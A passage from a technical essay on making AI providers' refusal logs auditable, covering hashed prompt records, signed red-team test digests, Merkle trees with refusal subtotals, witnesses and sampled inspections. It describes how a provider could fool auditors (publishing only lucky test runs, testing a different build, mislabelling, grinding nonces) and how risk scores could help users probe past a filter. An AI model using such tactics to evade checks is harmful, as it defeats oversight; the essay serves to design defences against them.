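A verifier needs all 2,000,000 records to check the completeness rule, so the scheme's privacy depends on what those records contain. Kamimura replaces the text of each prompt with its hash, using SHA-256 or something stronger, and does not require a nonce. Without one, anyone who has the records can guess a prompt, hash the guess and look for a match.

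The draft's own example shows how easily this works. It has an ATTEMPT with three hashes, each cut to its first 32 hexadecimal digits. They match the SHA-256 hashes of these texts:

| Field in the example | First digits of the hash | Matching text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 7f83b165… | "Hello World!" |
| Uploaded image | 9f86d081… | "test" |
| User | e3b0c442… | The empty string |

These are placeholders, so the example reveals no private information. But programmers recognise them because they have seen the hashes of these short texts many times, and anyone who already knows the hash of a real prompt can identify that prompt in the same way.

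Suppose someone wants to find out whom users have tried to undress. They take 10,000 names and 100 common wordings, such as "put [name] in a bikini", which gives 1,000,000 guesses. At a million hashes a second, a modest assumption, their computer takes one second to hash them all. They can compare every guess with all 1,000,000 prompt hashes in the log, so they only have to hash each guess once.

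A guess has to match exactly, so a different capital letter or an extra space makes it fail. Nobody is likely to guess a long, personal message word for word. Guessing is most dangerous for short, predictable prompts, such as the ones many people typed to Grok, and for text that the guesser has already seen and wants to link to a particular log.

Kamimura recognises the problem and recommends access controls, query rate limits, and deleting records after a time. These measures help against an outsider who searches the log through the provider's website, but do little against a verifier who has a copy and can test guesses on their own computer. In January, Kamimura discussed adding a *salt* (another name for a nonce here) but decided against requiring one because of the extra complexity. The October version doesn't mention salts.

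### Repairing the hash

The usual fix is to replace the plain hash with a commitment, H(nonce ‖ prompt), using a fresh 256-bit nonce for each request. The provider reveals the nonce only when someone needs to check that prompt.

Fresh nonces make it harder for a verifier to tell distinct requests from repeated attempts, because they hide repeated prompts that plain hashes would show. A provider could instead use one secret key for all the hashes. Identical prompts would still have identical hashes, and outsiders couldn't test guesses without the key. However, anyone with the key could test guesses against the entire log, so the provider couldn't safely reveal it to prove what a single record contained.

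The companion specification apparently requires salting. *CAP-SRP* implements it with 256-bit salts and cites the specification's privacy rules for the method. Under the draft, however, a provider can comply with a plain hash. The draft and the specification should agree, and the salted version is better.

The guide's code uses one salt per session, a compromise between the other designs. Repeated prompts are visible within a session but not across sessions. If the provider reveals the salt to settle a complaint about one prompt, the recipient can test guesses about everything else the user typed in that session.

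The guide also has the provider publish a commitment to the salts, so that an auditor can detect a false one. Suppose a complainant says that the system answered a certain prompt, and an auditor asks for the salt to look it up. Without the commitment, a dishonest provider could supply the wrong salt, and the auditor would find no match and conclude that the prompt was never in the log. But the guide hashes the prompt's salt and the user's salt together, so the auditor has to see both to check either. An auditor who only needs to examine a prompt can therefore also test guesses about the user's identity.

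The provider can also destroy a salt as a form of deletion. The hash remains in the log, but nobody can connect it with a prompt any more. The guide presents this as a way to satisfy the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A provider could also use it to prevent anyone from checking what a user had asked for, while still counting the refusal towards the total.

### What the other fields reveal

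Hashing a user's identity gives little protection if the identity is easy to guess. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second could try all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in under three hours. Usernames and email addresses are often public. Kamimura calls the field a pseudonym but doesn't specify how the provider should create it.

Timestamps can identify someone even without the user field. On the example day, the system receives about 12 requests a second. If you see a colleague send a message at exactly 14:03:45 and later get access to the log, you will find about 12 ATTEMPTs that fit. If you also noticed the time of another message in the same conversation, you can look for a session that includes both times, and there will probably be only one. You can then use its identifier to find the rest of the conversation's records. You still can't read the messages, but you might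 learn that the system refused three of them under the category for encouraging self-harm.

Rounding the times to the nearest hour wouldn't be enough, because the recommended UUIDv7 identifiers contain the time in milliseconds. Requests arrive 86 milliseconds apart on average, so the identifier alone almost singles out each request. The provider would need to use different identifiers or hide them from the verifier.

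Hashes of uploaded images are useful because a woman who suspects that someone has tried to undress her in a photograph could hash the picture and search for it. They are also risky because a stranger could do the same search to find out whether anyone has tried. The search only succeeds if the provider hashed exactly the same file, because cropping or recompressing a photograph changes its hash.

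The risk score could help people get past the filter. Someone testing different wordings could use the time they sent each one to find its record. If the scores fell from 0.94 to 0.71 to 0.52, they would know their changes were working. A provider can leave out the score, session and user fields, since they are optional and the completeness rule works without them. But leaving out the session and user makes repeated attempts harder to spot.

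### Checking the label without the prompt

In the October version, Kamimura writes that the provider must not store the original prompt. The January version applied this rule only to the signed records, so the provider could have kept the prompt in a separate database. Taken literally, the broader October wording would conflict with the chat histories that many services keep for their users, so Kamimura may still mean only the log.

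If the provider keeps the prompt outside the record, an inspector can ask for it, hash it, confirm that the hash matches the record and judge whether the DENY was reasonable. If the provider doesn't keep it, the inspector can only check prompts that someone else supplies, such as a user who complains. With only the hashes from a random sample of 500 refusals, the inspector couldn't estimate how many of the refused requests were harmful, or run the filter again to see whether it makes the same decision.

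With an unsalted hash, anyone can confirm a short, predictable prompt by guessing it, but even an inspector with a good reason to read a long, unusual prompt can't recover it. Salting solves only the guessing problem. For an inspector to check the labels as well, the provider would have to keep the prompts, probably encrypted and for a limited time.

Evidence from outside the log can expose some mislabelled requests. If a journalist finds an AI-generated image online, they can hash it and look for a GENERATE with the same output hash. If the provider recorded that request as a DENY, there won't be one. But the output hash is optional, and resizing the image changes its hash, so failing to find a match proves little.

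The January version also described a receipt for users whose requests the system refused. They could use it in an appeal, or to show that they had tried and failed to get the content. The receipt would also make it harder for the provider to drop that refusal from its log. It wouldn't help detect forbidden images that the system produced, because a user who received one would get no receipt and would have no reason to report the missing DENY. The October version leaves these receipts out.

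### Signed results of test attacks

Sabey's proposal avoids most of these privacy problems because it doesn't record anything about real users. The operator of a system attacks it with a published set of tests and signs a report of the results, called a *refusal digest*. Sabey designed the digest for software that governs AI agents, for example by deciding which agent may change a rule or take over another agent's authority. This software keeps a ledger of every change it accepts.

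For each test, the operator starts a fresh copy of the system, sets up the situation and attempts the attack. One test tries to push through an illegal amendment to the rules. If it succeeded, the ledger would contain an event called "AmendmentRatified". If the system refuses, it returns an error and that event never appears. The digest includes the description of the attack, the exact error message, the list of forbidden events and the complete ledger of the attempt.

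A verifier can do all this offline with the operator's public key. They confirm the signature on the digest, recalculate the hash of every event, check that no forbidden event appears in the ledger of a refused attack, and recount the results. If an attack succeeds, the operator records an "unexpected pass" and the digest is still valid, so the verifier has to compare the number of refusals with the number of attacks to find out whether the system refused them all.

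A dishonest operator could run the tests once and keep publishing the same good ledger. To prevent this, each digest includes a *seed*, a 256-bit value that determines the details that vary between runs, such as the identifiers in the setup and the order of some steps. A verifier recalculates these details from the seed and compares them with the ledger. An old ledger doesn't match a new seed because its identifiers came from an earlier one. The attacks are the same in every run, because readers need to know exactly what the operator tested.

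The operator chooses the seed. Sabey argues that choosing a convenient one gains nothing, because the system has to refuse the attacks under every seed. This is convincing for software with fixed rules, but much less so for an AI model that may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model refuses each of 50 harmful prompts 98 per cent of the time. It has about a 36 per cent chance of refusing all 50 in one run. An operator who runs the tests three times has a 74 per cent chance of at least one perfect result, and can publish that one and delete the others.

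Sabey recommends calculating each seed from the previous digest, which links the published runs in a chain. However, the operator can still discard a bad run before publishing it and start again from the same digest. A better protection for AI models would be to have an outsider run the tests or watch every run. Sabey acknowledges that the operator currently attests its own run, but expects a later version to let independent operators run the tests and countersign the results.

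The digest also doesn't identify which software build the operator tested. The operator could test a strict version while customers use a more permissive one, as with the Volkswagen emissions software. Sabey suggests a later version of the proposal could include a hash of the deployed software, with an independent witness to check it.

Adapting the format to a chatbot or image generator would take more work, because such a system has no ledger that would show a forbidden event. Somebody would have to judge from the output whether the model had refused. Publishing the test prompts would also let the provider train its filter to recognise them, and the public could use any prompt that unexpectedly got past the filter.

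Trial requests cannot verify the day's 11,500 refusals, even with a perfect series of digests. The tests can help estimate only the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and only for the kinds of attack in the published set. Kamimura describes the two proposals as complementary and suggests that a provider could use both, but neither author has defined a way to link the test results to the live records.

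## A log that proves its own totals

A verifier has to download all 2,000,000 records to check one day's refusal count in Kamimura's format. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 design can avoid most of this work. It stores running totals inside the Merkle tree, so the signed root fixes the count as well as the records. The totals extend a simpler structure, the *history tree*, which only lets a logger prove that it hasn't altered the log's past.

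### The history tree

Crosby and Wallach separate the *clients* who produce events from the *logger* who stores them, and *auditors* check the logger. At least one auditor must be honest. The design trusts clients only while they submit an event, because a client might later wish the event had never happened.

Each time a client submits an event, the logger gives it the next number, adds it at the right-hand end of the tree and signs the new root. Once the client has passed this root to auditors, the client and the logger can't remove the event without being detected, even by working together.

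Auditors can ask the logger for an inclusion proof, as in the first section, or for a consistency proof between two roots. Suppose the logger signed one root after three records and another after seven. For the consistency proof, it sends five hashes, which cover:

- records 1 and 2 together
- record 3
- record 4
- records 5 and 6 together
- record 7

The auditor combines the first two hashes, marks all later positions as empty, and should get the old root. Combining all five hashes should give the new root. Both calculations use the same hashes for records 1 to 3, so if both succeed, those records haven't changed. To hide a change to record 2, the logger would need a single hash that fits both versions, which is infeasible to find.

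Five hashes for seven records is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the log. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a consistency proof took about 1,200 bytes for roots two events apart and 2,500 bytes for roots two million events apart. The 800 MB that the first section compared with 3 KB is for the older *hash chain*, where an auditor connecting an old record to the latest hash needs every hash in between. In a log of 80 million events, that averages 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each.

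In results from 2009, the prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one core of a 2.4 GHz processor and spent 83 per cent of its time on signatures. It could reach 10,500 a second if another machine did the signing. The 80 million events were 4 million real ones replayed 20 times. The prototype used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, which cryptographers no longer consider secure. At the slower rate, it would have logged the example day's 2,000,000 records in 19 minutes, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle now.

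### Why somebody has to keep the old roots

The provider can rewrite the 300 records in the first section's example by starting a new branch of the log just before the first one, adding the changed records, signing new roots and abandoning the old branch. Every proof within the new branch will be valid. The only evidence against the provider is a root from the old branch that somebody kept. An auditor who has one can ask for a consistency proof, which the provider won't be able to produce. If the provider knows that nobody kept those roots, it can change the records without being detected.

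Crosby and Wallach allow auditors to check a random selection of roots, because a logger that tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. If auditors check 10 per cent of the roots and the provider tampers with 30 of them, it has only a 4 per cent chance of escaping detection. But a provider that tampers with just one root, perhaps after a bad newspaper story, has a 90 per cent chance. If the log publishes one root a day, auditors might as well check them all, since each check takes only a few kilobytes of data.

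### Adding up the refusals

Crosby and Wallach call their extension *Merkle aggregation*. Each record carries an attribute, each parent in the tree combines the attributes of its two children, and the hashes cover the attributes too. They designed it for searching logs. In a bank's log, for example, the attribute could be a transaction's value, and each parent could keep the larger of its children's values. An auditor looking for transactions above $10,000 can then skip any branch with a lower maximum and still be sure of finding them all.

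The attribute for counting refusals is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and each parent's value is the sum of its children's values. Crosby and Wallach don't include addition in their worked examples, but they mention earlier protocols that used similar trees to add up readings from untrusted sensor networks.

Every point in the tree has a hash h, a subtotal s, and a value v that fixes both. For a record X:

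- h = H(0 ‖ X)
- s = 1 if X is a refusal, otherwise 0
- v = H(h ‖ s)

For a parent with a left child L and a right child R:

- h = H(1 ‖ v_L ‖ v_R)
- s = s_L + s_R
- v = H(h ‖ s)

The provider signs the v at the top of the tree. Changing any subtotal changes the v at that point and every v above it, including the signed one.

Take eight records, of which the third, sixth and seventh are refusals:

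| Part of the tree | Subtotals from left to right |
|---|---|
| Single records (1 to 8) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Halves (1–4, 5–8) | 1, 2 |
| Root | 3 |

The provider publishes the signed v together with the root's h and the count of 3. Anyone can confirm that H(h ‖ 3) equals v, so the provider is committed to a count of 3. They can't yet tell whether the provider did the additions correctly.

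To test this, an auditor picks a record at random after the provider has signed the root, for example record 6. The provider sends the record, along with the hash and subtotal of record 5 (subtotal 0), of the pair 7–8 (subtotal 1) and of the half 1–4 (subtotal 1). The auditor sees that record 6 is a refusal, gives it a subtotal of 1, and works upwards:

1. Records 5 and 6: 0 + 1 = 1
2. Records 5 to 8: 1 + 1 = 2
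3. Root: 1 + 2 = 3

At each step, the auditor also calculates h and v from the formulas above. If the final v matches the signed one, all the additions between record 6 and the root are correct. The record can contain a commitment to the prompt instead of its text, but the auditor needs to see the outcome.

The attribute can also hold several numbers. The root for the example day could then show 988,000 answers, 11,500 refusals and 500 errors, or a separate count for each category. If the log runs for months, a verifier gets a day's count by subtracting one midnight's total from the next, and asks for a consistency proof between the two roots.

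The provider has to choose the attributes when it creates the log and can't change them later. This makes it harder to change the definition of a refusal after seeing the results. But if a regulator later asks for a category the provider didn't include, the tree can't supply a proven total for it.

### Catching a false subtotal

Suppose the provider wants the eight-record log to show 5 refusals instead of 3. If it changes only the root, every check fails, because the two halves still add up to 3. If it also raises the subtotal for records 1 to 4 from 1 to 3, the halves add up to 5, so checks on records 5 to 8 pass. Checks on records 1 to 4 still fail, because the subtotals of the two pairs below, 0 and 1, don't add up to 3.

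The provider can put the false number lower in the tree, where fewer checks will reach it. If the provider claims 3 refusals for records 3–4, only checks on those two records will reveal the incorrect addition. But two records can't contain three refusals, so auditors should also reject any subtotal that is negative or larger than the number of records below it.

With this extra rule, a provider that wants to add 3,500 refusals through false arithmetic has to put at least 3,500 records under false subtotals. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the example log's million records at random has a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Hiding 1,500 refusals is easier because it may affect as few as 1,500 records. The auditor then has a 78 per cent chance of picking an affected record, or 95 per cent by checking 2,000 records.

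These checks need little data. If each subtotal takes four bytes, a proof for one record is about 720 bytes, so 1,000 proofs take about 720 KB, plus the records.

The provider can also use the subtotals to produce a complete list of refusals. It opens every branch with a subtotal above zero and replaces the others with their hashes and zeros. In the same way, it can delete old answered requests and still prove that it deleted no refusals. When Crosby and Wallach tested this kind of deletion on 4 million events, keeping only those from one server, they could remove 98 per cent of the events and 95 per cent of the tree. Auditors have to finish their checks before the deletion, because the provider can't produce proofs for records it no longer has.

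### False labels and invented records

The tree can't catch mislabelling, because it adds up the 1s and 0s on the individual records without checking that they are correct. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients label their own events honestly, but in a refusal log the provider chooses the labels.

Invented records get through in the same way. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a dishonest logger or client can insert false entries whose attributes will reach the root. An auditor searching the log can discard irrelevant results, but every invented refusal changes a count. The design is therefore much better at stopping a provider from hiding refusals it has logged than at stopping it from adding false ones.

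Crosby and Wallach also describe a version in which clients encrypt their events and sign the attributes, so that auditors can check the totals without reading the events. This could prevent some mislabelling if an independent company ran the filter and signed each outcome, but not if the provider ran the filter and signed its own labels.

### What the subtotals give away

From the proof for record 6, the auditor also learns that record 5 wasn't a refusal and that exactly one of records 7 and 8 was. Proofs in a large log can leak the same kind of information. If 1.15 per cent of requests are refusals, scattered at random, there is a 48 per cent chance that the 63 nearest records in the tree contain none. In that case, one check reveals the outcomes of all 63 records, about five seconds of traffic. This adds to what timestamps can reveal about a particular user.

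Signing a new root after every event, as in the original design, would be much worse, because a rise in the published total from 4,071 to 4,072 would reveal that the latest request was refused. Publishing one root a day avoids this, but gives the provider until midnight to alter the day's records. Later designs hide the subtotals with encryption or commitments that still allow the hidden values to be added.

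The prompts also need protection, and a *verifiable random function* could provide it in place of the previous section's nonces and secret key. Valsorda uses one in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* to protect email addresses in a public log. It works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate, but that anyone can check with the public key. A provider could use it to prove that a record matches a particular prompt without letting anyone test guesses about the other records. Identical prompts would still produce identical values, so repeats would remain visible.

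### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these trees is in web security. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate from one of hundreds of certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and may have used it for weeks before anyone detected attacks on users in Iran. Google then proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue.

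Dowling, Günther and colleagues describe how certificate logs work in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*. A log's operator promises to add each certificate within a fixed time. Monitors download every new entry and check that successive roots are consistent, while auditors check that the operator has kept its promises. The paper proves that an operator can't present two different sets of records for the same root, or a valid consistency proof between conflicting histories, unless somebody breaks the hash function. It also proves that a dishonest monitor can't frame an honest operator for leaving out a certificate it did include. The provider of a refusal log would need similar protection, since some users and campaigners may make false accusations.

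On 14 September 2015, a subsidiary of the security company Symantec mistakenly issued certificates for two Google subdomains without Google's permission. Google employees monitoring the logs found them within three days, which they could do because Google knew which certificates it had requested. In a refusal log, only the user who sent the request can recognise a false entry like this.

Browsers also discourage omission by requiring evidence that a certificate is in the logs. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets out the rules that Google Chrome enforces, and Firefox has enforced the requirement on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms starting with*). An AI system's answer, by contrast, is just as useful to the user whether or not the provider logs it. A business customer's software could reject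 answers that arrive without a receipt, but people who want forbidden material have no reason to use such software.

The logs themselves need watching. In July 2025 an outside monitor, Andrew Ayer, found that one of the new "Raio" logs run by the internet company Cloudflare was missing some of its data. Cloudflare withdrew its application for browsers to accept any of the Raio logs (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). In March 2026 an outside monitor was already watching a replacement log that Cloudflare planned to submit later (discussion thread *Static CT Logs*, 2026). The replacement was growing by 20 to 30 entries a second, about the rate at which our example provider would produce records. Missing data isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists one of the company's logs as retired because of a software bug.

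### Gossip and witnesses

To detect equivocation, verifiers have to check whether they received the same roots. The original plan for Certificate Transparency was *gossip*, in which browsers, monitors and auditors share the roots they have seen. In *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues reported that gossip still had "next to no deployment in the wild". They blamed this on proposals that required major changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication between many participants, or a blockchain.

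They instead propose having a small group of *witnesses* sign each root. Each witness stores the last root it signed for each log and signs a new one only if the log supplies a valid consistency proof between the two. Verifiers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose the provider wants to report 11,500 refusals to a regulator and 8,000 to a researcher, using a different root for each, and each root needs signatures from two of three witnesses. At least one witness would have to sign both roots, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second. However, one dishonest witness could defeat the scheme by signing both roots while each of the others sees only one.

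Valsorda's demonstration requires signatures from two of three witnesses, but his organisation, Geomys, runs one of those witnesses as well as the log. In principle, Geomys could sign two conflicting roots and get one other signature for each. An AI provider's own witness therefore shouldn't count towards the required number.

If verifiers accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, a provider can show two versions of the log to separate sets of honest witnesses. Valsorda's solution is to give monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of eight overlaps with any group of three, so some witness must have seen both versions.

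Witnesses are cheap to run, but there are still few independent operators. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 small dedicated devices are in use, all backed by one team at Google, TrustFabric. According to Transparency.dev, in 2026 the team was also running a larger witness for testing and preparing one for production. Witnesses don't examine the records in a log, which helps with privacy but means they can't detect mislabelling or padding.

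The planned successor to Certificate Transparency relies much more heavily on witnesses. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each certificate authority keeps its own log and outside parties sign its roots. Some of these parties also keep full copies of the log, called *mirrors*. The change is mainly meant to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures take up thousands of bytes instead of 64, and today's certificates carry several. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to introduce the new certificates in Chrome. The design is still a draft, and the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists a new version from 1 November 2026.

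This arrangement is closer to a refusal log than the current one is, because the organisation that makes the decisions also writes the log. Mirrors would stop a provider from withholding records later, but every mirror operator would have the timestamps and other details that can identify users.

Today's witnesses couldn't check a tree with subtotals directly, because they are built to check ordinary Merkle hashes. A provider could also keep a second, ordinary log with one entry per day, giving the date, the refusal count and the root of that day's tree. Witnesses could sign this log without seeing any request records. Anyone could download a year's 365 entries and check that the provider had published exactly one count for each day.

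## Opening selected records to an inspector

A tree with subtotals proves that the provider added up its labels correctly, but someone has to read at least some of the requests to find out whether the labels are right. A group of newspapers used the courts in the best-known attempt to obtain an AI company's logs. The case is about copyright, not refusal counts, but it shows how outsiders get access to logs that they can't check cryptographically.

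### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train AI models. Other publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan handles them together. One question in these cases is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles to users. The evidence is in users' conversations, so in May 2024 the publishers asked for the logs related to their content.

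OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search its old conversations, because it compresses them and only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI and the publishers therefore negotiated a sample. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 the publishers chose the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to remove names and other identifying details.

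They then disagreed over how much of the sample the publishers would see. The publishers wanted all of it, while OpenAI wanted to run searches and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI argued that producing the rest would expose the private lives of millions of people who had no part in the case. In a letter to the court, the publishers called this concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

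Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) summarises the reasons. Conversations without copied articles were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. Judge Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that three safeguards protected them: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties may do with the evidence. OpenAI says the publishers can search the logs but can't copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*).

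In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) say the first version that OpenAI delivered contained over 19 billion redactions, and they quote Judge Wang calling the data "unusable". She put the number at more than a thousand per conversation. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. In March, Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

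The publishers also allege in their motion that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and told the court it couldn't search its logs when it already had tools to do so. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations in the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August, denying that it had violated the order to preserve logs or misrepresented its ability to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

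The court had the power to demand the logs, but it had to rely on OpenAI's statements about what the company had stored, deleted and replaced. If OpenAI had published a root each day committing to that day's conversations, an inspector could have checked that each conversation it supplied was the one the publishers had chosen. The inspector would have needed the text as it was before OpenAI removed any names, because removing them changes the hash. A root also would not have recovered anything OpenAI had deleted.

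### A record whose fields open separately

The court mostly had to choose between whole conversations and none. *Selective disclosure* lets a provider open some fields of a record and keep the others hidden. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a format for this, SD-JWT, which became an IETF standard in November 2025. It is mainly useful for digital identity documents, where the holder might want to prove their age without showing their address.

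Take one refusal from the example day, which an inspector should be able to classify without learning who asked for what:

| Field | Value | Opened? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | refused | Yes |
| Category | sexual image of a real person | Yes |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | Yes |
| Policy version | 7.2 | Yes |
| Time | 11:35:24 | No |
| User | account 5520817 | No |
| Prompt | "put [name] in a bikini" | No |

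The provider draws a separate 128-bit nonce for each field and writes the nonce, the field's name and its value on one line, called a *disclosure*. For the category, this might be:

`["k3Jv9QmZt0aXw7LrB2cYdg", "category", "sexual image of a real person"]`

The provider converts the line into a standard text encoding and hashes the result with SHA-256. It then signs a record containing only the seven hashes, in an order that doesn't reveal which field is which, and adds that record to the Merkle tree. It stores the seven disclosures separately.

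To open the record, the provider sends the inspector the signed record, its inclusion proof and the four disclosures marked "Yes". The inspector then:

1. checks the provider's signature on the record
2. uses the inclusion proof to check that the record lies under the published root
3. hashes each disclosure and looks for the result among the seven hashes
4. rejects the record if a disclosure has no matching hash, or if any hash appears twice

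If the provider changed the category to "fraud" in the disclosure, the category's hash would no longer match. The three remaining hashes don't help the inspector guess the prompt or the user, because each has its own nonce.

The standard separates the *issuer*, who signs the record, from the *holder*, who decides which fields to open, and verifiers normally trust the issuer. In a refusal log, the provider is both, so it could show different inspectors different versions of the same record. The hashes hide the names of the fields as well as their values, so the provider could sign a record with eight hashes, including one giving the category as "sexual image of a real person" and another giving it as "fraud". It could open the first for a regulator and the second for a researcher. Each would see one valid category and assume that the extra hash belonged to another hidden field.

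A provider can close this loophole by leaving the field names readable and hiding only the values, which SD-JWT also allows. Inspectors should then require exactly one hash for each name. The readable names reveal nothing about individual requests as long as every record has the same fields.

### What the unopened fields still reveal

Hashes all have the same length, so the hash of an unopened prompt doesn't reveal the prompt's length. The time of a request is harder to hide, because an inclusion proof shows the record's position in the tree. If the provider logs requests in order, record 482,913 of 1,000,000 probably dates from around 11:35. An inspector who sends a few requests and learns their positions can estimate the time more precisely. The provider could shuffle the day's records before building the tree, but then it couldn't commit to any of them until the day was over.

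Opened fields can also reveal hidden ones. If policy version 7.2 was in use for only 20 minutes, opening the policy version field reveals the time of the refusal to within 20 minutes. If a business customer has its own log and only one refusal in it that month concerned self-harm, the business might easily guess which employee made the request.

Inspectors can learn more by working together. Everyone who inspects a record receives the same signature and the same seven hashes, so if the provider opens the time for one inspector and the category for another, the two can match their copies and learn both.

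### Letting chance pick the records

The provider and the inspector can use a random number that neither controls to select which records to open. If the provider chose the records, it would pick ones that look good, while an inspector might use the choice to look for a particular person.

At midnight, the provider publishes the signed root of the day's tree, along with the count of 11,500 refusals. At an agreed time afterwards, a public source produces a random value. This could be a lottery draw or a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random values on a fixed schedule. Anyone can then hash that value with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to get 300 different numbers between 1 and 11,500, which identify the refusals to inspect.

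The subtotals from the previous section determine which record each refusal number refers to. In the eight-record tree, records 3, 6 and 7 are refusals. The left half has a subtotal of 1, so the inspector knows that refusal number 2 is the first refusal in the right half. Records 5 and 6 together have a subtotal of 1, and record 5 has 0, so refusal number 2 is record 6 and the provider can't substitute another record.

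The provider has to publish the root before anyone knows the random value. Otherwise, it could correct only the 300 records that the value selects. Calculating the random value from the root would also be unsafe, because the provider could change a single nonce to get a new root, and therefore a new sample, and repeat this until the sample contained no wrong labels. If 5 per cent of the refusals had wrong labels, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about once in 4.8 million attempts. At a million hashes a second, the provider could find such a sample in a few minutes.

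A cleared inspector, such as a regulator's employee or an auditor bound by confidentiality, then reads the outcome, category, prompt and reply for the 300 chosen refusals. The record needs an eighth field for the reply, and the user's identity stays hidden. If the provider can't open a record, the inspector has to count it as wrong. Otherwise, the provider could claim to have lost the embarrassing ones, and the inspector would face the same argument the publishers faced over the replaced conversations.

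### What 300 records can prove

If a share p of the refusals have wrong labels, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is approximately:

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent. So if the inspector finds no wrong labels, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, or 114 of the 11,500 refusals. In other words, a log with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. A few errors raise the limit quickly:

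| Wrong labels found in 300 refusals | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit for all 11,500 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 114 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 181 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 295 |

If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of records inspected, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent in a large log takes about 3,000 records. Counts by category need separate samples, because a general sample of 300 will include only about six refusals from a category of 230.

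These limits cover only errors that an inspector can recognise. If the provider counted its 500 technical errors as refusals, about 4 per cent of the labels would be wrong, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some records with no reply. But if the provider answers a harmful request, records it as refused and invents a reply such as "I can't help with that", the inspector will see a harmful prompt with a suitable refusal and find nothing wrong.

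Padding also passes inspection, since the system really did refuse the invented requests. If 3,500 of 15,000 refusals came from an employee's script, about 70 of the 300 in the sample would come from it. An inspector might notice 70 similar prompts, but a careful provider would vary them.

By reading the prompts, the inspector can also estimate how many refusals were needless, which can't be worked out from the count alone. In the second section's example, 3,500 of the 11,500 refused requests were harmless. A sample of 300 would contain about 91 of these, so the inspector would estimate that 30 per cent of the refusals were needless, plus or minus 5 percentage points, or between 2,900 and 4,100 refusals.

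### Why the inspector also has to sample answers

In the same example, a sample of refusals can only partly explain why the count rose to 13,000. If the rise came from needless refusals, the sample would show it, because their share would have risen to 38 per cent. But even an inspector who read all 13,000 refusals couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or the same filter had faced more attacks, because those two cases differ in the harmful requests that the system answered.

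To find harmful requests that were answered, the inspector has to sample the answered requests, where harmful ones are rare. On the original day there were 2,000 among 988,000, or about 0.2 per cent. A sample of 300 answers has a 54 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the inspector could conclude only that fewer than about 9,800 got through. Estimating the number to within 20 per cent would mean reading about 47,000 conversations, almost all of them harmless and private. Relevant conversations were even rarer in the copyright case, so a small random sample would have been little use to the publishers.

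The inspector can save some reading by concentrating on requests that the filter nearly blocked. Suppose 20,000 of the answered requests had risk scores just below the limit, and these included 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful ones. Reading 1,000 of the 20,000 would turn up about 75 harmful requests, for an estimate of 1,500, plus or minus about 330. The inspector would miss the other 500 harmful requests, which the filter misjudged most badly, because they are among the 968,000 with low scores. A program could do some of the reading, as a later section explains.

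Sampling answers also helps if the provider is hiding refusals to avoid accusations of censorship, because refusals it has relabelled as answers will never appear in a sample of refusals.

### Keeping prompts that users expect to disappear

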